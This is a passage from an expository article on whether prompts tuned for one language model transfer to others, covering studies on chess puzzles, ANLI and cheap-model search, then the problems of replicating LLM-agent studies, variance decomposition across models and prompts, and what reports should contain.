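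The last row also shows that a native prompt can be far from the best one. The translated prompt beat o4-mini's native prompt by 11 points, even though nobody had tested the translated prompt on that task with o4-mini.

### Eleven models and 110 moves

Chlenski and colleagues, who found only moderate agreement between models in their deletion tests, also tuned a prompt for each of their eleven models and tried it on the other ten. They used GEPA, a search method in which one language model reads another's failed attempts and rewrites the prompt. They tested the prompts on 400 questions from the hardest round of ANLI.

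Moved prompts lowered the target model's accuracy by an average of 1.4% compared with its baseline prompt. They therefore failed even the easier test, gain over seed. They did little damage, though, because the target models gave the same answer as before to 90.4% of the questions on average.

The team stresses that the matrix is asymmetric, meaning that moving model A's prompt to B gives a different result from moving B's prompt to A. Some asymmetry would appear by chance, because with 400 questions and about one answer in ten changing, a single result can easily be off by two or three percentage points. The average over all 110 moves is steadier than any single result, though the moves all share the same questions.

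Chlenski and colleagues also asked whether a moved prompt makes the target model behave more like the source. Across questions, they correlated the gap between the two models' log-odds under the baseline prompt with the shift in the target's log-odds under the source's tuned prompt. The average correlation was 0.71 with Qwen 2.5 14B as the target, which seemed to move towards whichever model's prompt it received, and −0.09 with Llama 3.1 8B as the target.

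This measure can be high for reasons unrelated to the source model. Suppose the target's log-odds on two questions are 4 and −4, the source's are 1 and −1, and the new prompt only makes the target less confident, halving its log-odds to 2 and −2. The gaps from target to source are −3 and 3, and the target's shifts are −2 and 2, so the gaps and shifts correlate perfectly. Any prompt that halved the target's log-odds would have given the same result, whichever model it was tuned on. A control with prompts tuned on a third model would show whether the correlation depends on the source model.

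### Chess puzzles

The results in chess are more mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on chess puzzles. Each model received a written description of the position and a list of the legal moves, and it solved a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution. The seed instruction was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The study used six search methods to look for a better instruction on 559 training puzzles, and used another 559 puzzles for testing.

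Lesort and colleagues then took the best prompt from each of seven source models and tried it on each of the other seven models. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, served only as a target because no search had improved its prompt. Of the 49 moves, 31 raised the target's accuracy above its seed score, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged.

How well a prompt transferred depended a good deal on the model it was tuned on. The prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, a model that picks from the list of legal moves and writes no text, helped all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points (0.18 points is one puzzle). It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, more than the 16.28% that DeepSeek averaged with its own best search method, so the regret was negative. Of all the prompts, the one tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite most improved the model it was tuned on, but it harmed five of the seven others.

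The two measures also diverge for Jev's prompt. It beat the seed on Flash Lite, raising accuracy by at most 3.1 points, but Flash Lite's best native search gained 7.6, so the regret was at least 4.5 points.

Several features of the study weaken the count of 31 against 16:

- Seven of the 31 rises come from Jev's prompt. The other six prompts produced 24 rises and 16 falls, a split that chance could easily produce.
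- Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its best single score on the test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. That inflates the native gains and may favour prompts that happen to suit those puzzles.
- They didn't correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons, so two or three of the 49 moves could look like significant improvements by chance. The tests were also one-sided, so they could never mark a loss as significant.
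- Each test compared three runs on the same puzzles with three baseline runs, which shows whether a result repeats on those puzzles but not whether it would hold on new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers in every run, so the study marked any change in its score as significant.

Flash Lite's prompt may have transferred poorly because of its worked examples. The search method that worked best for Flash Lite produced prompts that were 78% examples by length. Another method, which adds only examples from puzzles the model has already solved, raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 6.1 points and lowered Luna's by 8.5, although the examples weren't the same. Luna normally wrote about 1,500 tokens before each move and Flash Lite wrote 14, so examples that go straight to the answer may have cut Luna's reasoning short. Muse Spark, the other model that wrote at length, also lost about 3 points.

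### Searching on a cheap model

The strongest evidence that tuned prompts transfer comes from Oved and colleagues, who wanted to make prompt optimisation cheaper. In this process, one model answers test questions with each candidate prompt, and another reads the failures and rewrites the prompt. Answering takes more than 96% of the tokens, so they used a cheap model for that and a strong one for the rewriting. They then used the finished prompt, unchanged, with a more expensive model.

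The search cost 5.6 to 14 times less than native tuning for most target models, and 25 to 54 times less for two Gemini models that write long chains of reasoning. In 36 of 48 cases, the moved prompt scored at least as well as the target's native prompt. In relative terms, it scored 2.8% higher on average and 6.1% lower at worst. By a count from the published scores, the moved prompt also beat the seed prompt in 47 cases.

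However, some of the native prompts were weak. Six of the 48 cases involve two of these prompts, Haiku's on IFBench and GPT-5.6 Luna's on HotpotQA, and account for more than half of the total advantage. Without them, the average advantage falls from 2.8% to 1.4%. Luna scored 50.4% on HotpotQA with its native prompt and 52.2% with the one tuned on gpt-4.1-mini. A different search method, with a different budget, produced a native prompt for Luna that scored 57.1%. Oved and colleagues note that giving more weight to the more precise results brings the average slightly below zero.

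A larger problem is that the target model rewrote the native prompts itself, while a stronger model rewrote the moved prompts. Oved and colleagues separated the roles of rewriter and target in an experiment on IFBench, with Haiku as the target.

| Model answering during the search | Model rewriting the prompt | Haiku's score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | Sonnet 5 | 54.6% |
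| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | 56.0% |

In the headline comparison, between the second and third rows, the moved prompt scores 7.5 points higher. But it scores 1.4 points lower when Sonnet writes both prompts, and 7.6 points lower when Haiku writes both. With only three searches per row, neither of these losses is certain, but the moved prompt's lead in the headline comparison clearly comes more from the better writer than from the change of model. This hardly matters to someone paying for a search, since the cheap method gets within 1.4 points of the best row at about a ninth of the cost. It does matter a lot for the question of transfer, because regret can be measured fairly only when the same model writes both prompts.

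The prompts in the first two rows scored almost the same on gpt-4.1-nano, 41.2% and 40.2%. A developer who saw only those scores would have had no reason to expect a 15-point difference on Haiku. The same thing happened on HotpotQA, where prompts that scored 46.2% and 47.4% on nano scored 44.8% and 53.7% on Haiku.

### Cut-down examples and creative prompts

Tuning a prompt can also mean shortening it. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a prompt that teaches a model to turn descriptions of programming tasks into logical formulas. They shortened its 1,749-character worked example separately for each of six open models. A program split the example into pieces, removed some, and kept the cut only if the model still produced the right formulas for two test inputs, twice in a row. When the program could remove no more pieces of that size, it tried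 smaller ones.

On average, 65% of the characters were unnecessary. In one run, Llama 3.3 70B needed about 220 characters, while Mistral Small 24B needed nearly 1,100. Most of the explanatory prose was removed, and the remaining text was mostly labels and logical expressions.

Alfageeh and colleagues then gave each model the versions they had shortened for the others. Some models' versions still worked on other models, and some models could use nearly any version, however short. Transfer depended on both what the cutting had removed and what the target model could do without. However, the study used only two test inputs, and a version passed if it reproduced a fixed output, which is a different standard from either yardstick.

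The method used to find a prompt may also carry over to another model, rather than the prompt itself. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of system prompts that make a model's writing less repetitive. They favoured prompts that moved the model's output away from its default behaviour and from the prompts already chosen, as long as quality stayed above a threshold. Across three open models and four creative tasks, their method ranked first among those tested in 8 of 12 settings. Average diversity rose from 1.92 to 3.43 on a five-point scale, and quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30.

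This shows that one search method can work with several models, but it doesn't test whether a prompt found for one model would work with another. It might not, because the search measures novelty against a particular model's defaults, and a prompt that departs from one model's defaults could describe what another already does. Search methods also don't always carry over between models. In the chess study, one method was best for four of the models and another for three, and none of the six methods improved Luna's average.

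### The same yardstick for every study

The studies that seem to contradict each other mostly report different comparisons, so it helps to put them side by side.

| Study | Gain over seed | Target regret |
|---|---|---|
| Oved and colleagues | Positive in 47 of 48 cases | Zero or negative in 36 of 48 |
| Lesort and colleagues | Positive in 31 of 49 | −1.3 points in one case, at least 4.5 in another |
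| Chlenski and colleagues | −1.4% on average | – |
| Wang and colleagues | None for o3 on Terminal-Bench | 2.4 to 10.8 points on HumanEval |

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. The same prompt can have both a regret of 7 points and a gain over seed of 7 points, as happened for HoVer on Haiku. But the first three studies disagree even about gain over seed, so something else must also differ between them.

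### Upward, sideways and downward moves

Oved and colleagues suggest that prompts transfer well from weaker models to stronger ones and badly between models of similar ability. They cite Wang and colleagues for the second claim, but the main examples in that study involve models of different ability. Wang and colleagues moved prompts from GPT-4o to o3, which they call more capable, and from GPT-5 to Llama 3.1 70B, which is weaker. Neither study compares moves to stronger models with moves between similar ones while keeping the task and search method the same.

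In Oved and colleagues' results, "upward" means towards a more expensive model, which isn't always a better one. In 17 of 75 comparisons between neighbouring price levels, the more expensive model scored lower. Qwen3-8B, an open model they ran themselves, scored 68–70% on LiveBench-Math, while gpt-4.1-mini scored 60–61% with the same prompts. Those prompts had therefore moved to a weaker model, but mini still did as well with them as with its native prompt. The prompts tuned entirely on mini did go to stronger models, where they scored below Haiku's native prompts on all four tasks and below Luna's on two.

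Even a direct comparison of opposite directions can mislead. Llama's prompt cost GPT-5 only 2.4 points on HumanEval and GPT-5's prompt cost Llama 10.8, which looks like evidence that upward moves are safer. But GPT-5 was close to the ceiling. Its failures rose from 1 to 5 out of 164, and Llama's from about 34 to 51. On the log-odds scale the upward move was the more harmful of the two, with a loss of 1.6 against 0.6. (The counts for GPT-5 are tiny, and the doubt about Llama's 68.7% remains.)

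The evidence against moving a prompt to a smaller or weaker model is somewhat stronger. Some of the largest losses that Wang and colleagues found occurred when a prompt was moved from a large model to a much smaller one in the same family. In chess, Flash Lite was stronger than five of the seven models that were given its prompt. But differences in size don't always matter, since the same wording was best or second best for all three sizes of Qwen3 that Choi tested.

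### Explicit wording

Oved and colleagues also suggest why moving a prompt from a cheap model to a stronger one might work. A cheap model fails when instructions are ambiguous, so the rewriting model has to spell everything out, and a stronger model can use the clearer text. A strong model fills gaps in the instructions itself, so a search on it may select a prompt that still has them.

Their counts are consistent with this. Across 52 pairs, the prompt from the cheap search was typically 29% longer than the native one. Relative to length, it had 26% more directives such as "must" and "never", and nearly three times as many capitalised words. The results with shortened examples also fit, since a version cut to the minimum for one model may lack something another model needs.

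But different models also wrote the prompts in each pair, and Sonnet may write more explicitly than Haiku. The IFBench experiment counts against the idea that a weak answering model is enough, because the prompt that Haiku rewrote using nano's answers did worst. Oved and colleagues describe the link as a correlation because they didn't test the effect of making a prompt more or less explicit.

### Room for improvement

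The best explanation for the disagreement about gain over seed is that some seed prompts left out more than others. The seed prompts in Oved and colleagues' study were 12 to 74 tokens long. On HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.4% with the seed because it tended not to give the short answers that the scoring program required. A prompt tuned on a cheaper Gemini model raised the score to 58.0%, and its native prompt to 56.6%. An instruction to answer briefly helps any model that doesn't already do so, because the test requires brief answers. On HotpotQA, the moved prompts did at least as well as the native ones in all 12 cases. On HoVer, where the model has to write good search queries, they did so in 7 of 12.

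In the other two studies, a tuned prompt had less of this kind of information to add. In the Meta test, the baseline prompt already named the three possible answers, and the program could read the model's choice from their probabilities. In chess, the prompt listed the legal moves, and most models rarely gave an invalid one. A tuned prompt therefore had to make the model better at the task itself, and the results were mixed or slightly negative. This fits Çelebi and Penczynski's finding that detailed codebook rules helped every model on the tasks whose categories the models didn't already know.

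When there is little room for improvement, moving a prompt can't raise scores much and usually doesn't lower them much. On LiveBench-Math, all 12 of Oved and colleagues' moved prompts scored within about 3% of the native ones. Occasionally the seed prompt scores best. On IFBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73.1% with the seed prompt, 71.2% with its native prompt and 69.7% with the moved one.

The three studies differ in other ways that could explain their results. Chlenski and colleagues ran short searches, with 20 rounds of 20 questions, while Oved and colleagues scored between 1,839 and 7,051 answers per search. A short search may fit the prompt to quirks of a few questions instead of finding anything useful to other models.

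Prompt ablation could test this directly. An experimenter could sort a tuned prompt's sentences into those that describe the task and its scoring and those that correct the source model's habits, then test both models with each group removed in turn. If some prompts transfer well because they supply missing task information, removing the first group should lower both models' scores, and removing the second should lower only the source model's.

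## Repeating a study of language-model agents

Repeating the merging study could mean running the same prompt on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro again, running it on other models, or giving the same two models a differently worded prompt. Getting the same result in one of these ways is only weak evidence that the others would produce it too.

| What changes | What agreement supports | What disagreement could mean |
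|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The published figures weren't a fluke or an error | Chance, an unreported setting, or a change in the model |
| The model | The conclusion holds beyond one product | The models differ, or the prompt suits one of them better |
| The prompt | The conclusion doesn't depend on one wording | The wording matters, or the new prompt asks for something else |

Broader claims need more kinds of repetition. A rerun is enough to check whether o3 rarely collides when given one particular prompt. The claim that language models can stand in for human drivers also needs testing with other models and other prompts. For the claim that prompt components don't transfer between models, a rerun with more trials would show whether o3 and Gemini really differ, and tests on other models would show how common such differences are.

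### Why an exact rerun is often impossible

Most people will soon be unable to rerun the merging study. OpenAI is scheduled to shut down o3 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1, on which Mooi developed the prompt, on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as a replacement for o3, but using it would test a different model. Google still offers its Gemini 2.5 models, but since September 2026 only to people who had used them before. In a forum post titled *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer with a new project reported getting only an error message.

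Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these papers relied on at least one model version that its developer had marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that no longer ran. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used still ran.

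Obstacles other than model retirement can also make a study hard to repeat. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes an attempt that started with 69 articles using OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both partially. It attributes much of the difficulty to problems that also affect software-engineering studies that don't use language models.

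A model can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2025, Google redirected a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March to a newer version dated 6 May. A developer's post on Google's forum, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), describes signs that the redirection started and then stopped, so one dated name may have led to different models within days. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced both changes, but a researcher who misses the announcement may not notice, because a program that uses the old name still gets a reply. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which tracked GPT models on identical prediction tasks for 18 months, warns that such sudden changes can disrupt a project even when someone later finds the cause.

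Changes to the interface can break a study too. In May 2026, Google introduced a new reply structure in one of its interfaces, and in June it removed the old structure, so a parser written for the old one would fail. In September it replaced the tools of its Antigravity agent. The agent used to edit a file by rewriting all of it, and now it replaces a range of lines, which is a different task for the model. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to end on 30 November 2026. A researcher who kept the only copy of a prompt there would need to move it by then.

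Even if none of this happens, sampling makes results vary. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, had eight open models list the rules and conditions in a prompt, with two to five identical calls for each prompt. In 72% of the 127 combinations of prompt and model, the calls did not all return the same set of parts. Replies can differ even at a temperature of 0, which Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, attribute to parallel hardware and to the way servers group requests. A different number on a rerun therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the replication failed. The replicator has to check whether the old and new results differ by more than two runs of the original study would have.

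Open models offer some protection against losing access, since anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy. But Sarkar ran them through a commercial service, which withdrew four of the eight within ten weeks. Anyone who downloaded those four to repeat the study would be running them with different software from the service's.

### A fixed prompt or a retuned one

When the original model is gone, the replicator has to choose another and decide whether to keep the prompt. Suppose the original study tuned its prompt on model A, and the replicator gives that prompt to model B. The difference between the two scores is then

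A's score − B's score = (A's native score − B's native score) + B's target regret

The bracketed term compares the models when each uses its native prompt, and the regret is what B loses by using A's prompt instead of its own. A comparison with a fixed prompt gives only the sum of the two, so it can't separate the difference between the models from the effect of how well the prompt fits each one. For instance, some of Gemini's collisions in the merging study may be due to a prompt that happened to suit o3 better.

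Retuning the prompt for model B reduces the regret but changes the treatment. If the new result differs from the old one, the replicator can't tell whether the model or the new instructions caused the difference. Retuning also gives the replicator many chances to find a prompt that produces the hoped-for result.

### Simulated people

In simulations of people, the argument for keeping the prompt fixed is that it serves the same purpose as the instructions in a human experiment. Psychologists don't reword a questionnaire for each participant until the answers match what they expected. If a researcher tunes a prompt until the simulated answers match the human ones, the match is no longer evidence that the model resembles people.

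The argument for retuning a prompt is that the same words may work as different instructions in different models. Researchers who run a survey in two countries translate it, because keeping the words fixed would change what the second group understands. Two recent studies measured how much these choices matter, and their results give some support both to retuning the prompt and to keeping its wording fixed.

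In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They gave each copy a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in its opponent. They wrote the persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, with nearly the same content, and ran each version 30 times. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the cooperation rate. The last two in the top row were calculated by subtraction from other published differences.

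| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| List to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% of the time with the list. From the prose version alone, a researcher would conclude that it cooperates even when told to seek an advantage. The size of the format effect clearly differs between models, but the small falls for Gemini and DeepSeek in the second row are not significant, so they don't establish a reversal.

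Part of the effect comes from the interaction between the two players. When GPT-5.2 played against simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, changing from prose to a list shifted its cooperation rate by an average of only 27.1 points. Two copies of the model can move each other's choices further in whichever direction they start. But for DeepSeek, the effect was 8.8 points smaller with two copies than with the programs.

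Some conclusions were less fragile. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 users and measured how strongly they favoured others with the same opinion. Changing the persona from bullets to prose lowered this measure by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 and 0.035 for Gemini, with no significant change for the other two models. The bullets gave each user's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose gave it in words, so more than layout changed. Changing how often users were active had a significant effect of between 0.068 and 0.108 in all four models.

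These results weaken the case for a fixed prompt, because the original wording may be one of several equally reasonable wordings that give different answers. But they don't support retuning either, because someone who could choose among the three formats could report almost any level of cooperation for GPT-5.2.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much a result can change with the researcher's choice of model, settings and prompt. The study simulated 85 real people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on feelings about racial groups. It used 252 configurations, which combined nine models at different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions. The real people's answers to the two questionnaires had a correlation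 of 0.26. In the 232 configurations that gave usable data, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

Some of that spread is chance. Even if every configuration had the same true correlation, samples of 85 would give estimates from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The observed range is much wider, and it was just as wide among the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of 0. The average across all configurations was 0.21, close to the human figure, but a researcher who reported only one configuration could have found a strong positive relationship, a negative one or none.

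Choosing a configuration after seeing the results also makes success almost certain. Cummins repeatedly split the real people into two halves and checked whether the other half or a simulation better predicted one half's correlation. At least one configuration beat the real people in 99.7% of splits, though on average fewer than half of the configurations did. In a second test, 66 alternative configurations of a well-known published simulation had correlations with the human data ranging from 0.23 to 0.84.

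A replicator can avoid this circularity by retuning the prompt on something other than the result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the replicator could adjust the prompt until the model states the payoffs correctly, without looking at how often it cooperates. The replicator could also tune on one set of human data and test on another.

### Tests of capability and safety

Retuning the prompt for each model is easier to justify when the question is what a model can do, because a failure with a fixed prompt may show only that the prompt was bad for that model. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue that a company choosing a model should tune a prompt for each candidate, since it would do so before using the model anyway. They ranked five models on eight tasks before and after tuning the instructions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order stays the same and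 −1 if it reverses, averaged only 0.23, roughly what results when four of the ten pairs of models switch order. On GSM8K, tuning changed which model ranked first.

The result probably overstates how much tuning matters. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once, and a second search might have produced a different order. On tasks where all the models already do well, tiny changes in score can also change the ranking. The paper doesn't name the five models, which date from 2024, so nobody else can check the result.

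The case for a fixed prompt is that every model gets the same instructions and evaluators have less room to favour one. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that a well-meaning developer can distort a ranking by reporting results from the prompt that worked best during development. A fixed prompt also suits a test of how models perform for ordinary users, who don't tune their prompts. If evaluators retune the prompt for each model, they should use the same search method, search budget and prompt-rewriting model every time, and keep the test questions out of the search.

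In safety evaluations, whether to tune the prompt for each model depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. To find out whether a model *can* help with something dangerous, the evaluator should tune the prompt extensively for each model, because a fixed prompt may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. To measure how often an agent misbehaves in normal use, it is better to give every model the same sample of realistic prompts, because tuning a prompt to provoke or prevent misbehaviour would distort the rate. One prompt is not enough, since in the stored-state study adding a file to the prompt could change which model broke the rules least.

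### Crossing prompts with models

A study can avoid the choice by running each of several prompts on each of several models. For example, a replicator could tune one prompt on model A and another on model B, then test both prompts on both models. These invented scores are percentages of trips without a collision.

| | Prompt tuned on A | Prompt tuned on B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86 | 70 |
| Model B | 72 | 80 |

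Model A leads by 14 points when both models use A's prompt, but model B leads by 10 when both use B's. When each model uses its own prompt, A leads by 6. A study with only one of these comparisons would not have shown that the leading model depends on the choice of prompts.

The usual way to analyse such a table is to split each score into parts:

score = average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + noise

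The average of the four scores is 77. Model A averages 78 and model B 76, so the model effects are +1 and −1. The two prompts average 79 and 75, so the prompt effects are +2 and −2. Adding these up predicts 77 + 1 + 2 = 80 for model A with its own prompt. The actual score is 86, which leaves an interaction of +6. The other three cells give −6, −6 and +6. (The prompt-model interaction, as defined earlier, is 16 − (−8) = 24 points, four times the size of this term.)

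If these are the long-run averages and each run of the experiment has 200 trips per cell, chance adds a variance of about 9. Squaring the other effects puts them on the same scale as this variance.

| Source | Variance | Share | What a large share permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 2% | Ranking the models without naming a prompt |
| Prompt | 4 | 8% | Recommending a prompt without naming a model |
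| Interaction | 36 | 72% | Only conclusions that name both |
| Noise | 9 | 18% | No conclusion from a single run |

A large prompt or model share supports a general conclusion only if the interaction share is small by comparison. With two models and two prompts, the better prompt differs between the models exactly when the interaction share exceeds the prompt share, and the better model differs between the prompts exactly when the interaction share exceeds the model share. Here the interaction share exceeds both. If the prompt effects had been +8 and −8 with the same interaction, both models would have done better with the same prompt, but one would have gained more.

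The share of variance due to noise depends on how much data goes into each score. With one trip per score instead of 200, it would be about 98%, even with the same models and prompts. Researchers should therefore state what counts as one observation.

With many models and prompts, a similar calculation shows how far the effects of prompts carry over. If noise is averaged out, the expected correlation between two models' scores across the prompts is

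prompt share / (prompt share + interaction share)

Haase and colleagues ran the necessary experiment. They used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times. A program counted the ideas and scored their originality.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
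| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Noise | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The formula gives a correlation of 0.75 for originality and 0.28 for the number of ideas. A prompt that made one model more original therefore tended to make others more original too, but prompts had smaller effects on the number of ideas, and those effects were mostly specific to the model.

The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. The ten prompts included deliberate strategies, such as a creative persona, as well as misspellings and changes of order. Ten trivial rewordings would probably have given a much smaller prompt share. The choice of models matters just as much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma results, changing the prompt from prose to a list produces almost no interaction between prompt and model when GPT-5.2 is compared with Claude Haiku 4.5. The interaction is nearly as large as the average effect of the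 prompt when GPT-5.2 is compared with DeepSeek.

Several other details of the design affect what the shares mean:

- The prompts have to ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that variants keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. It also points out that averaging over more prompts reduces the noise from wording but does nothing about the choice of model, which a study should report separately.
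- Each combination needs repeats. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) crossed 16 models with three prompting strategies but had only one rating for each combination of model, strategy, question and classroom transcript, so it could not separate the highest-level interaction from noise. Similarly, Romanou and colleagues treat their prompt share as an upper limit when the model samples its replies, because it then includes some of the sampling noise.
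- A small share for repeats doesn't always mean that individual replies are stable. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeats explained only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance, but about a quarter remained unexplained, and that quarter may include chance differences on single questions.

For an ablation, the researcher would treat the presence or absence of each component as another factor and cross it with several wordings of the whole prompt. As the earlier arithmetic showed, detecting interactions takes many more trials than detecting simple effects, so testing two or three components with enough trials would be more useful than testing seven once each.

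It also helps to decide in advance which changes should affect the result. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the phenomenon being studied, such as how many like-minded users are connected in a network, from changes that aren't part of it, such as the layout of a persona. If a result depends on the first kind, the researcher can state the conditions under which it holds, but a result that depends on the second kind may be an artefact. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* says that researchers should make claims no stronger than such checks can justify.

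### What a report must contain

A replicator can do none of this without knowing what the original researchers did. The merging study shows how much can be missing: the full prompt appears only in the thesis, and some published percentages don't fit the stated number of trials. A report on language-model agents should include at least the following:

- **Full prompts.** These include system prompts, tool descriptions, error messages and every ablated version, as text that doesn't depend on a provider's storage.
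- **Dated model versions.** Dong and colleagues found an exact version in only 14% of mentions of closed models. The name "GPT-4o" alone covers at least two versions on OpenAI's current list. Because providers can redirect names, the report should also give the dates of the runs and the service that supplied the model.
- **Settings.** Temperature, reasoning effort, token limits and time limits can all change a result. One of the models that Sarkar tried never returned a successful reply, and the likeliest cause was the time limit in Sarkar's own software.
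- **Tuning history.** Readers need to know which model the researchers tuned the prompt on, how many versions they tried, what score they used to choose between them, and whether the test data played any part.
- **Failed parses.** The report should count them for each model and prompt and explain what the software did next. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, a reply that remained unreadable after one retry counted as defection, whereas Cummins excluded simulated people with incomplete answers.
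- **Repeat counts.** These should appear for every combination of model and prompt, along with any runs that the researchers excluded or merged. When Sarkar switched between two reasonable rules for merging repeated measurements, four of the eight models' results changed.

Dong and colleagues also ask authors to plan for the model's retirement by publishing its raw replies, naming an open model as a substitute and testing it on the same task, or stating that an exact repeat will be impossible. Raw replies let others correct a parser or run a missing significance test years later. They don't show how the retired model would have responded to a different prompt, so researchers have to run any extra prompts they need while the model is available.
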